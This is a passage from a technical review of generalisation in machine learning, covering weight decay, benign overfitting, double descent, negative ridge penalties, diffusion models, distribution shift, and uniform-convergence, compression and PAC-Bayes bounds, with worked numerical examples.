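The argument is weaker against norms used as penalties, because training with weight decay does not leave the scale of each layer arbitrary. For a fixed product uv, u² + v² is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, where it equals 2|uv|. Weight decay on this unit is therefore equivalent, at the minimum of the penalised loss, to a penalty of 2λ|uv|, which rescaling does not change. This resembles the penalty that E and colleagues derived for two-layer networks. So a norm can be a sensible penalty even if it is a poor guide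 to the gap of an arbitrary network.

This defence fails for networks with normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. The weights just before such a layer can shrink tenfold without changing the network's function, so penalising their size doesn't favour one function over another. The penalty still affects training by shrinking these weights. In ordinary gradient descent, halving them doubles their gradient, so each step changes them four times as much relative to their size. Zhang and Louis prove that, for such networks, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same predictions at every step as training with a suitable exponentially increasing learning rate and varying amount of decay. The weights in the two procedures can still differ in size by orders of magnitude.

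### Weight decay and noise in training

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, argue that weight decay helps by changing the course of training. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-18 image classifiers with the same weight decay but different initial learning rates, then lowered all the learning rates to the same small value. The networks ended with the same training loss and the same weight norm, and therefore the same value of R̂(w) + λ‖w‖². Yet the networks that started with a large learning rate had the lowest test error. The size of the penalty cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for every network.

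In their explanation, once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by making its weights larger. As the loss approaches zero, so does the noise in the gradients from small batches. Weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps both the loss and the noise above zero while the learning rate is large. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that this noise acts on average like an extra penalty on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights.

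In their experiments, this sensitivity fell steadily as the product of the learning rate and the weight decay increased, while the test error was lowest at an intermediate value of that product. This supports the conjecture, but their derivation relies on several approximations and does not prove it. The explanation also fits Jiang and colleagues' results, in which sharpness tracked the effect of weight decay and the norm did not.

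Another experiment separates weight decay's effect on the gap from its effect on the fit to the training data. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on between 10,000 and 5 million images for the same total number of iterations, which meant 500 passes over the smallest set and one over the largest. On small sets, the training error was zero with or without weight decay, but weight decay lowered the test error, so the whole improvement came from a smaller gap. With a single pass over 5 million images, the gap disappeared, but weight decay still helped slightly by speeding up training.

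### Weight decay in language models

Developers have usually trained large language models on each piece of text about once. Each batch is therefore new to the model, and the loss on it before the update is an unbiased estimate of the expected risk. There is almost no gap to shrink, so weight decay can help only by lowering the training loss.

D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay had no regularising effect in their language-model experiments. It was equivalent to a change in the effective learning rate, which led to a lower training loss. It also prevented instability when they trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory. The developers of GPT-3 had described their weight decay as providing a small amount of regularisation, but D'Angelo and colleagues doubt that regularisation was the main benefit.

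Overfitting returns when developers run short of text and repeat it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, restricted training to 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) and allowed unlimited computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes over the data made the held-out loss rise. Larger models did not solve the problem, as a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes:

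| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. At their learning rate of 0.001, this shrinks each weight by 0.32% per step instead of 0.01%. With this tuning, the held-out loss fell steadily as the models grew. A curve fitted to these losses gives about 3.60 at 300 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion, and approaches 3.43 as the models grow further.

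These results suggest that strong weight decay shrinks the gap, because extra passes normally keep lowering the training loss while the held-out loss rises. But held-out losses alone do not show how much of the improvement came from a smaller gap, or whether the decay works by keeping the weights small or by changing the noise in training. The learning rate and number of passes also changed. So D'Angelo and colleagues' broader claim, that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser, remains unsettled for repeated text.

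The best amount of weight decay also depends on whether a model will be used alone or averaged with others. Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of several 300-million-parameter models trained with different random seeds. With the settings that were best for a single model, the estimated loss for an unlimited number of averaged models was 3.34. Using less weight decay and more passes over the training data reduced it to 3.27, although each model overfitted more. Averaging removes some of the errors that the models do not share, so minimising each model's gap would have made the combined prediction worse.

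*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) comes closer to separating the harm of weight decay from its benefit. It fits a formula for the loss that includes a penalty for repeating data. Strong weight decay reduced the coefficient of this penalty by about 70%, but it made the loss worse at every compute budget when the data was used only once. This is compatible with the finding by D'Angelo and colleagues that ordinary amounts of decay help. The best amount of decay increased with the compute budget and as data became scarcer. The coefficient is an estimate from the fitted formula, not a direct measurement of the gap, but the pattern matches the trade-off in ridge regression.

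Weight decay is only one of the settings that matter when text is repeated. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that batch size materially affects the best achievable loss. The loss improved further when each pass divided the text into sequences differently, and when the model used one table of word vectors for both input and output, with weight decay applied to it. These experiments used dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token. According to the paper, its conclusions may change for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time.

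## Is a small gap the same as not overfitting?

People use the word "overfitting" for at least three things. Some mean a large generalisation gap. Others mean that expected risk rises as training loss falls, either during training or as the model gets bigger. Still others mean that a model predicts worse than an available alternative that fits the training data less closely. These problems often occur together, but a model can have a large gap and still predict as well as possible.

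### Four predictors for the same noisy labels

Suppose two classes are equally common, and a fixed rule determines each input's true class. The recorded label is wrong 10% of the time, in the training data and in new data alike. The inputs are continuous, so no training input ever recurs. Four predictors then compare as follows:

| Predictor | Training error | Gap | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
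| Constant: always predicts the same class | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rule: always predicts the true class | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Memoriser: follows the rule, but repeats the recorded labels at the training inputs | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nearest neighbour: repeats the label of the closest training example | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The figures for the constant and the rule are averages over samples. The last row assumes enough data that the closest training example nearly always has the same true class as the new input. The prediction is then wrong when exactly one of the two recorded labels is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Ranade and Sahai (2026) note in *The Fourth Quadrant* that this method's error approaches roughly twice the lowest possible error.

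The constant predictor has no generalisation gap, but it makes five times as many errors as the memoriser. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the gap does not measure a model's absolute error.

The memoriser overfits only in the sense of having a large gap. Its training error is 0, compared with 0.1 for the rule, but the two have the same expected risk, and no other predictor has a lower one. The nearest-neighbour predictor overfits in all three senses. It has the largest gap, and it makes nearly twice as many errors on new data as the rule, which fits the training data less closely.

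### Why an interpolating model's gap cannot vanish

An interpolating model has zero training loss, so, as in the discussion of stability, its gap equals its expected risk. The gap is therefore at least R*, the lowest expected risk that any function could achieve. More generally, every model satisfies

R(w) − R̂(w) ≥ R* − R̂(w).

This holds for every sample, however large, and for every training method.

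With flipped labels, R* is the noise rate, here 0.1. For squared error, it is the noise variance σ². If a classifier disagrees with the rule on a fraction q of new inputs, its expected risk under flipped labels is 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q = 0.1 + 0.8q, which is never below 0.1. As the training set grows, a good interpolating model's risk may approach R*, but its gap then approaches R* too, rather than zero, because its training error is zero. Any valid upper bound on its gap in the flipped-label example must therefore be at least 0.1, even with unlimited data.

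The gap is the sum of two parts:

R(w) − R̂(w) = [R* − R̂(w)] + [R(w) − R*].

The first bracket is how far the training loss lies below the noise level, and the second is the excess risk. Only the excess risk makes predictions worse than they need to be. The memoriser's gap of 0.1 comes entirely from the first bracket. The nearest-neighbour predictor's gap is 0.1 + 0.08, and the constant's is −0.4 + 0.4. Among models that interpolate, the first bracket is the same, so a smaller gap means better predictions. When models have different training losses, the gap can rank them wrongly.

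### Fitting noise without harming predictions

The memoriser is an artificial example, because it already follows the right rule. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long et al., 2019) studies an ordinary training method that can have nearly the same effect. When there are more variables than examples, many weight vectors fit every label exactly, and the method picks the one with the smallest norm. Ridge regression approaches this solution as λ falls to zero, and gradient descent reaches it when it starts from zero weights.

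To see how this can work, take the earlier ridge regression example, with 100 examples, 20 input variables and noise variance 1. Now add m weak variables that have nothing to do with the labels. Their values are independent, with mean zero and a small variance v. Let X hold the original variables and Z the weak ones. The minimum-norm solution gives the original variables the weights

Xᵀ(XXᵀ + ZZᵀ)⁻¹y.

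Each diagonal entry of ZZᵀ is a sum of m squares, close to mv. When m is much larger than n, the other entries are small enough that ZZᵀ is approximately mv times the identity matrix. The formula then gives the ridge regression weights for λ = mv/n. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, prove that this approximation becomes exact as m grows with mv held fixed.

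The fit on the original variables is therefore a ridge fit, which leaves residuals, and the weak variables fit those residuals exactly. If the mean squared residual is r, the weights on the weak variables have a squared length of about nr/(mv). In a new example, the values of the weak variables are independent of these weights, so they add an error with variance of about v × nr/(mv) = rn/m, which is small when m is much larger than n.

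With m = 10,000 and v = 0.002, the implied λ is 0.2, the best value in the earlier example. If new inputs have the same covariance as the training inputs, the results are approximately:

| Method | Training error | Gap | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the 20 variables | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Ridge regression on the 20 variables, λ = 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| Minimum-norm fit on all 10,020 variables | 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

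The minimum-norm fit has nearly three times the gap of least squares but predicts slightly better. If there were only 1,000 weak variables with the same total variance, the minimum-norm fit's risk would be about 0.1 higher than that of ridge regression.

Bartlett and colleagues give conditions that cover inputs with any pattern of variances. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Let k be the smallest number of directions one can set aside so that the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times n times the largest of them. Define the effective number of weak directions as

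Rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)²/(vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …).

If k is well below n, the noise adds an excess risk within a constant factor of

σ²(k/n + n/Rₖ).

The first term is the usual error from estimating k coefficients, and the second is the error from noise in the weak directions. In the example, k = 20 and Rₖ = 10,000, so the terms are 0.2 and 0.01. The total variance, relative to v₁, must also be small compared with n, or the fit may shrink the true coefficients too much.

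So there must be many weak directions, but their total variance must not be too large. For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, few patterns of variance meet both requirements. Bartlett and colleagues show that variances proportional to 1/(i ln²(i + 1)) meet them, while a power law such as 1/i² does not. The requirements are much easier to meet when the number of dimensions is finite and grows faster than n. The variances can then shrink very quickly, provided every direction also contains a little noise, with the same variance in each.

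Bartlett and colleagues caution that their assumptions fail even for very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, extend the idea to networks whose internal features change during training. They divide the training outputs into directions along which training reduced the loss and those along which it did not. They prove that noise in the second group cannot affect any test prediction. Noise in the first group can, but they argue that the randomness of small batches limits how much accumulates.

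### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Every interpolating model has a large gap when labels are noisy, as the noise-level argument shows, so the gap alone does not show how much harm the fitting has done. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by how the expected risk behaves as n grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the risk approaches R*. It is tempered if the risk settles at a higher but still useful level. It is catastrophic if the risk grows without limit or, in classification, reaches the level of random guessing. The nearest-neighbour predictor is tempered because its risk approaches 0.18, where R* is 0.1.

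Mallinar and colleagues find all three outcomes in kernel regression, which is linear regression on a large, often infinite, set of features computed from the input. If the variance of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the interpolating fit's risk approaches ασ². The Laplace kernel has α = 1 + 1/d for d-dimensional inputs, so with σ² = 1 its risk approaches 1.5 in two dimensions and 1.1 in ten. The Gaussian kernel's feature variances fall faster than any power of i, and its interpolating fit is catastrophic. In all these cases, adding a fixed ridge penalty to the total squared error, which corresponds to a λ that shrinks as 1/n, makes the fit benign. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with it.

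Mallinar and colleagues also trained neural networks on images with some of the labels flipped. Networks that interpolated were tempered, in that more data did not reduce their test error to the best possible level. Their error on correctly labelled images rose roughly one for one with the share of flipped labels, as it does for the nearest-neighbour predictor. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, the error on a two-digit version of the SVHN house-number images approached zero as n grew, even with many flipped labels.

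In a simpler experiment, every label was 1 plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the best predictor always outputs 1 and has risk R* = 1. At first, the network's training and test losses fell together, and the test loss came close to 1. Once the training loss fell below 1, the network had to be fitting noise, and the test loss rose for the rest of training. This is overfitting in the sense of rising risk, and early stopping would have prevented it. But a training loss below R* does not always raise the risk, as the memoriser shows.

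### Double descent

In double descent, risk rises and then falls again as a model grows. Curth found this in linear regression when risk was measured at new inputs. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, illustrate it by fitting polynomials to noisy samples of a smooth function. The test error peaks when the number of coefficients equals the number of examples, and beyond that point the minimum-norm fit passes through every example.

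The peak occurs because, with equal numbers of coefficients and examples, there is only one exact fit. The training inputs hardly vary in some directions, so fitting the noise there takes very large weights. With more coefficients there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise over many directions. Beyond the peak, the training loss is zero, so the gap equals the risk, and both shrink as the model grows. The number of parameters is therefore a misleading proxy for the gap in this range.

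Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, ask whether tuning the penalty removes the peak. One of their examples has 500 uncorrelated Gaussian variables, a noise variance of 0.25 and true coefficients with ‖w*‖ = 1. They vary the number of examples instead of the number of variables, and the risk again peaks when the two are equal. The expected risk in this example is approximately:

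| Examples | No penalty | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 490 | 13.9 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Without a penalty, nearly doubling the data from 250 examples to 490 makes the predictions far worse, but the risk keeps falling as examples are added if the best penalty is used. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for uncorrelated Gaussian inputs and a linear function, more data never raises the expected risk of ridge regression with the best λ, which has the same formula as in the earlier ridge example. They prove a similar result for larger models, using random projections of the inputs to vary the number of variables. The penalty removes the peak in risk because it limits the weights in the directions where the training inputs hardly vary.

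Their experiments suggest that this also works for some neural networks. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With too little weight decay, the test error had a peak as width increased. With the best weight decay for each width, the test error fell almost steadily, but no single weight decay was best for every width.

Tuning λ does not always prevent more data from increasing the risk. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a problem with two variables, one with exact labels and one with very noisy labels. One example contains only one of the variables, but a sample of two can contain both, and a single λ then has to suit one variable that needs no shrinkage and one that needs a lot. The best achievable risk rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two.

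### When the best penalty is zero or negative

Weak variables can act as a ridge penalty, so an additional penalty may shrink the weights too much. Kobak and colleagues found signs of this in data from 64 rats, using the activity of 3,116 genes to predict ten clinical measurements. With 50 randomly chosen genes, ridge regression clearly needed a positive penalty. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest cross-validated error for five of the ten measurements. For four others, a penalty close to zero was nearly as good as the best.

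They then simulated 64 examples in which all the variables were correlated with each other and had the same effect on the label. With more than about 600 variables, the best penalty was negative. With 1,000 variables, the best penalty on the total squared error was −150, equivalent to λ ≈ −2.3.

A negative penalty cancels part of the shrinkage that the weak variables cause. In the example with 20 original variables, the best total penalty is about 0.2, and the weak variables supply mv/n of it. The best explicit penalty is therefore about

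λ = 0.2 − mv/n.

This is zero if the total variance of the weak variables is 20, and −0.3 if it is 50. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives a formula of the same form.

A negative penalty is hard to interpret as a stand-in for the gap, because it rewards large weights, while the gap is positive for an interpolating model. With more variables than examples, R̂(w) + λ‖w‖² has no minimum when λ is negative, because w can grow without limit in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. The ridge formula still gives a solution if λ is not too far below zero, but that solution no longer minimises a sum of fit and penalty.

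Negative penalties help when the label depends mainly on directions in which the inputs vary a lot. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove that when training and new data share a distribution, a negative λ can be best only if there are more variables than examples. They cite earlier work showing that the best λ is positive if the true coefficients point in a random direction. The best λ also depends on the inputs used for testing. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive an equation for the best λ when the training inputs are reused with new labels, and every solution is positive. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports that zero or negative penalties can also help in certain two-layer neural networks.

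Ranade and Sahai show how far this can go with a single training example. Its label is 1, its informative coordinate is 10, and it has 1,000 other coordinates whose squares sum to 1,000. The label is always exactly a tenth of the informative coordinate. The learner starts from zero and takes one gradient step, so its weights are a multiple of the training input. Fitting the label exactly gives the informative coordinate a weight of only 0.009, when it should be 0.1. The average squared error on new inputs is then 0.83, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

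The best multiple is ten times larger. It predicts 10 for the training example, so the training error is 81, but the error on new inputs falls to 0.09, a gap of about −81. Because the weights are proportional to the irrelevant coordinates of the training example, the contributions of those coordinates add up on that example but mostly cancel on a new one. Ridge regression with a penalty of −990 gives the same weights. The training input is fixed in this example, but Ranade and Sahai report the same pattern in a companion paper where training and new inputs share a distribution. They also describe a non-linear method that predicts well without the large training error.

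### Why diffusion models cannot overfit harmlessly

Whether interpolation is harmless depends on what the model has to fit. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Training adds noise of varying strength to the examples, and the network learns the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable.

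In regression, an exact fit fixes the predictions only at the n training inputs. A diffusion model also has to fit the noisy versions of each example, which spread over the whole space. At each noise level, only one score function fits the training set perfectly. At low noise, this function points towards the nearest training image, so a model that follows it reproduces its training data.

Let s* be the score for the true distribution at some noise level, and ŝ the score for the training set. Every network s satisfies

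‖ŝ − s*‖² ≤ 2‖ŝ − s‖² + 2‖s − s*‖².

The two terms on the right measure how far the network is from ŝ, which fits the training set perfectly, and from the true score s*. Both terms cannot be small if ŝ and s* are far apart, as they are at low noise because the noisy training set consists of n separate clusters. For a network fixed in advance, averaging this inequality shows that the training and expected losses, each measured from its own minimum, add up to at least half the average distance between ŝ and s*.

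A separate proof covers trained networks. Under one standard weighting of the noise levels, both losses can be small only if

n ≥ (8√d·σ)^(−d′/2),

where d is the number of values in an image, σ is the lowest noise level, and d′ is the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of ways in which the images can vary. If 8√d·σ is 0.1, this requires 100,000 examples for d′ = 10 and 10 billion for d′ = 20. The theorem assumes that σ is small enough and d large enough, but it holds for any network architecture.

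There is no second descent without harmless interpolation. Farghly and colleagues trained image-generating networks of different sizes to convergence on part of CIFAR-10. The smallest networks produced poor images, larger ones produced good new images, and the largest produced copies of the training images. As network size increased, the test error fell and then rose, as in the classical account of overfitting.

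Farghly and colleagues identify two features of normal training that prevent this. One is that a single network usually handles every noise level, so its output cannot change too sharply between them. They show that, in a linear model, sharing weights across noise levels acts like a ridge penalty at the low levels, where overfitting does the most harm. As they widened the range of noise levels used to train an image network, its training error at the lowest level rose, while its test error first fell and then rose. The other feature is early stopping. With the best stopping time, test error no longer grew with network size.

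### When the distribution changes

The gap compares two averages over the same distribution D. If people use the model on data from a different distribution, with expected risk R′(w), the identity needs a third term:

R′(w) = R̂(w) + [R(w) − R̂(w)] + [R′(w) − R(w)].

A small gap does not limit the last bracket. In the example with flipped labels, the rule has no gap, but if the true classes later swap for a quarter of the inputs, its error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. A change in the data can also make a model look better. If someone corrects all the labels in the new data, the memoriser's error falls from 0.1 to zero.

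Patil and colleagues study how such changes affect the best ridge penalty. They distinguish covariate shift, where the distribution of the inputs changes, from regression shift, where the relationship between inputs and labels changes. Either shift can make a negative penalty best in cases where it otherwise never would be. Under regression shift, this can happen even with fewer variables than examples.

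The ridge example with 20 variables shows why. Suppose every true coefficient is 50% larger in the new data. The average expected risk on the new data is then

1 + [1.5 − 1/(1 + λ)]² + 0.2/(1 + λ)².

The risk on the new data is lowest at λ = −0.2, where it is 1.375, because the weights now need to be larger than the training data suggest. At λ = 0.2, the best value without the shift, it is 1.58. The gap at each λ is the same as before, since neither the training data nor D has changed. Patil and colleagues prove that, if λ is tuned to the new distribution, the risk of ridge regression still never rises as the number of examples per variable increases. But this tuning requires labelled data from the new distribution, or some other knowledge of how it differs from D.

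## Can bounds on the gap explain why large networks generalise?

A class-wide bound that covers everything a large network can represent is vacuous, because the network can fit random labels. But training may reach only a small part of that class, and a bound over the reachable part might be much smaller. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, give examples where this narrowing does not help. (Uniform convergence is the usual name for a class-wide bound that shrinks as the sample grows.)

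### A good classifier with a vacuous class-wide bound

Their examples include linear classifiers and neural networks trained by gradient descent. A small linear case shows how the argument works. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One input coordinate carries the signal and equals 0.07y. Another 10,000 coordinates are pure noise, and together they form a Gaussian vector of length about 1. The learner starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step on 100 examples, using the loss −y(w·x), which gives weights proportional to

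w = y₁x₁ + … + y₁₀₀x₁₀₀.

The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, so it is right when y(w·x) is positive. On a new example, the signal contributes about 0.5 to y(w·x), and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 0.1. The classifier is therefore wrong on fewer than one in a million new examples. The weights also contain the noise vector of each training example, which adds another 1 to y(w·x) on that example.

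Reversing the noise vector in every training example, while leaving the labels and the signal alone, makes the noise subtract 1 from y(w·x) instead of adding it. This lowers y(w·x) to about −0.5, so the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original. So for almost every sample the learner might receive, there is an equally probable one whose classifier is nearly perfect on new data but wrong on every example in the first sample. A bound on the absolute gap has to cover that classifier too, so it must be close to 1, even though the classifier the learner outputs has a gap near zero.

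Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the bound stays above 1 − ε even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent outputs and whose test error is below ε. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), defines the tightest class-wide bound possible for a given algorithm and distribution, and shows that it is vacuous in these settings, so no choice of class would give a useful bound. This is consistent with the theorem that learnability in classification requires class-wide bounds that shrink with n. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that learnability is a property of a whole learning problem, and that such bounds can still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution.

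The result is limited because a guarantee needs only an upper limit on the signed gap, and the gap that defeats the bound in the example is negative. The classifier's error on the reversed sample is far higher than its expected risk. Once we discard every classifier with an expected risk above ε, no remaining gap can exceed ε, but that limit assumes the low risk we wanted to prove. The thesis also notes that its results leave open whether class-wide bounds work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

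Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that a class-wide bound can still help if we apply it to a different model. They pair the trained model ŵ with a surrogate w̃ and, in effect, split the expected risk as

R(ŵ) = R̂(w̃) + [R(w̃) − R̂(w̃)] + [R(ŵ) − R(w̃)].

In the example, we can build a surrogate by averaging the trained weights over the noise while holding the labels fixed. The noise coordinates average to zero, leaving only the signal coordinate. The surrogate is the same for every sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. The surrogate also makes no errors. The last bracket is below one in a million.

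A surrogate may also fit the training data less well than the model it replaces. For the memoriser that repeats noisy training labels, the underlying rule is a natural surrogate. Its training error is 0.1 rather than the memoriser's 0, but its average gap is zero and its expected risk is the same as the memoriser's. Bounding the last bracket, however, requires knowing about the noise, and a learner rarely does. Surrogates can therefore help to prove that a method works on a known distribution, but they don't by themselves certify a network trained on photographs.

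### Why no bound is tight for every problem

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) extend the negative results beyond class-wide bounds. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the expected risk for every algorithm and every distribution. They prove that no bound computed only from the training data, the trained model and the model class can be uniformly tight when the class is too rich for the amount of data.

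Suppose there are 1,000 images, coin flips decide their true labels, and the training sample covers 500 of them. The class contains every possible labelling. Consider two learners:

- One ignores its data and always outputs the same labelling, which happens to be the true one. Its expected risk is 0.
- The other picks at random among the labellings that fit the sample. It is wrong on about half of the unseen images, so its expected risk is about 0.25.

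In both cases, anyone who sees only the sample and the model sees a model that labels the 500 training images correctly and assigns seemingly random labels to the other 500. Any estimate of the risk from these alone must therefore be off by at least about ⅛ in at least one case. A valid upper bound has to be at least about 0.25 for the second learner, so it is at least about 0.25 too high for the first.

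The theorem gives the same figure for any class of large VC dimension d when n is at most d/2. An estimator that is accurate for learners like the first must also be off by about ⅛ or more on roughly half of the theorem's combinations of algorithm and distribution. Gastpar and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why Jiang and colleagues found so many bounds to be loose. Gastpar's group thinks the theorem covers many norm, sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds when they are applied to large networks, but accepts that other researchers may classify these bounds differently.

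A held-out set avoids the problem because it supplies new data. Knowing the algorithm can also help. If we know that the first learner ignores its data, its training error is a fair estimate of its risk. Gastpar and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, for bounds that may use a complete description of the algorithm.

Let each input be a list of d digits from 0 to 10, and let the label be a weighted sum of the digits modulo 11, with unknown weights. Two different sets of weights agree on exactly one input in 11, so a learned rule is either perfect or wrong on 91% of inputs. Suppose the learner has n training examples, with n less than d, and prefers rules that use only the first n digits. If the true rule uses only those digits, the learner identifies it on about 90% of training sets. If the true rule uses other digits as well, which the learner cannot tell from the training data,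 then on about 90% of training sets it still finds a rule of its preferred kind that fits every example, but that rule is wrong on 91% of new inputs.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for learners like this one, every estimator has some distribution on which it is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4. By comparison, flipping a coin to choose between 0 and 0.91 would be wrong half the time. They also prove more generally that the better an algorithm does on the problems it favours, the less accurately any bound can be used to determine whether the present problem is one of them.

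Gastpar and colleagues defend the relevance of the digits example to image recognition by saying that neural networks can represent the two-digit version of these rules, and that some architectures can learn a suitable subset of them by stochastic gradient descent. Both theorems rule out a bound that is tight on every problem, but not one that is tight on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound should state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight.

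### Bounds from compressed size

The description-length bound is valid for every distribution but small only for some. It is necessarily vacuous in the digits example, because n weights take as many bits to write down as n labels. Wilson argues that real data are different, and that bounds of this kind already explain most of what seems puzzling about large networks.

After their random-label experiments, Zhang and colleagues proposed testing any measure of generalisation by whether it differs between natural and random labels. The VC dimension fails this test because it depends only on the hypothesis class. The description-length bound passes because random labels require a long description. With ten classes, 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits of information. Anyone with the images and a model that fits every label can recover the labels, so for almost every random labelling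 the model's description must be at least that long. The penalty is then at least 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous however well the network is compressed. Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bound showed the same contrast between natural and random labels.

With real labels, a much shorter description can be enough. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. By a rough calculation, for a network with no errors on 50,000 training images, the simplest description-length bound reaches 16.6% only if the description is shorter than about 4,000 bits (500 bytes), while the PAC-Bayes-kl bound allows about 13,000 bits. The guarantee applies to the compressed network, and does not directly cover the original if compression changes the predictions.

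Wilson's explanation for such short descriptions is a "soft inductive bias". This means leaving the class of models large but preferring some members to others. The simplest case is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty

Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. The penalty grows with the degree of the term, so the fit uses high powers only where the data demand them. In Wilson's example, a polynomial of degree 150 gives a sensible fit to structured data but can also pass through pure noise. Wilson believes that large networks have a similar preference, and reports that larger networks can often be stored in less memory after training than smaller ones. If so, a bound based on stored size can fall as the network grows, while a bound based on the number of parameters rises.

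The argument is weaker for networks that fit noisy labels perfectly. Suppose a two-class problem has 50,000 examples and 10% of the labels are flipped at random. An interpolating model has to store the pattern of flips, which contains about 23,000 bits. Its description-length penalty is therefore at least 0.40, even if its expected risk is only 0.1. More data does not help, because the number of flips grows in proportion to the number of examples. The kl bound lowers the limit to 0.28, which matches the worst-case error that Zhu and colleagues calculated for this noise level. This is better than the 0.5 error of guessing, but it cannot show that fitting the noise was harmless. Compressing the network until it no longer encodes the flips would give a much better guarantee, but for a model that no longer interpolates. The compressed model then plays the same role as Negrea and colleagues' surrogate.

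### Extending the bounds to language models

Wilson also cites work by Lotfi and colleagues in 2024 and Finzi and colleagues in 2025 that extends the bounds to language models with billions of parameters. The simple bound does not apply to language models because their usual loss, the cross-entropy of the next token, has no upper limit, and because the tokens in a text depend on each other.

We can easily fix the first problem by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over its vocabulary, giving the uniform distribution 10% of the weight. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, every token then has a probability of at least 1 in 500,000, so the loss never exceeds about 13.1 nats. Mixing raises the loss by at most 0.11 nats per token.

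For the second problem, we can compare the loss on each token with its expected value given the text before it. For a model fixed in advance, these differences have mean zero even when the tokens depend on each other, and Hoeffding's inequality extends to their sum. But the resulting guarantee limits the average loss on other tokens that could have followed the same passages of training text, and does not directly limit the loss on new documents. The difference is similar to that between predicting new labels at old inputs and predicting new labels at new inputs.

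A hypothetical model shows how large the bound might be. Suppose each parameter takes 4 bits to store after compression, and there are 20 training tokens per parameter. The penalty is then

13.0 × √(4 ln 2/(2 × 20)) ≈ 3.4 nats,

where 13.0 is the range of the loss. If the training loss is 3 nats, the guarantee is 6.4 nats, while guessing uniformly would give 10.8. The bound is therefore not vacuous, and it stays the same if the model and the training text grow in proportion. It is also very loose. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and 6.4 nats to choosing among about 600.

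### What the prior must already contain

PAC-Bayes bounds use a prior in place of a description language, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues ask how much of the explanation the prior has to supply. For Catoni's bound, the best possible guarantee is

−λ ln Z + λ ln(1/δ) + 1/(8nλ),

where Z is the prior average of exp(−R̂(w)/λ). Apart from n, λ and δ, this depends only on how much prior probability lies at each level of training error. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that the same holds for most PAC-Bayes bounds. If two data sets produce the same spread of training errors under the prior, their best guarantees are identical, even if one has real labels and the other random ones. The bound can separate the two only if networks drawn from the prior, before any training, are more likely to fit the real labels.

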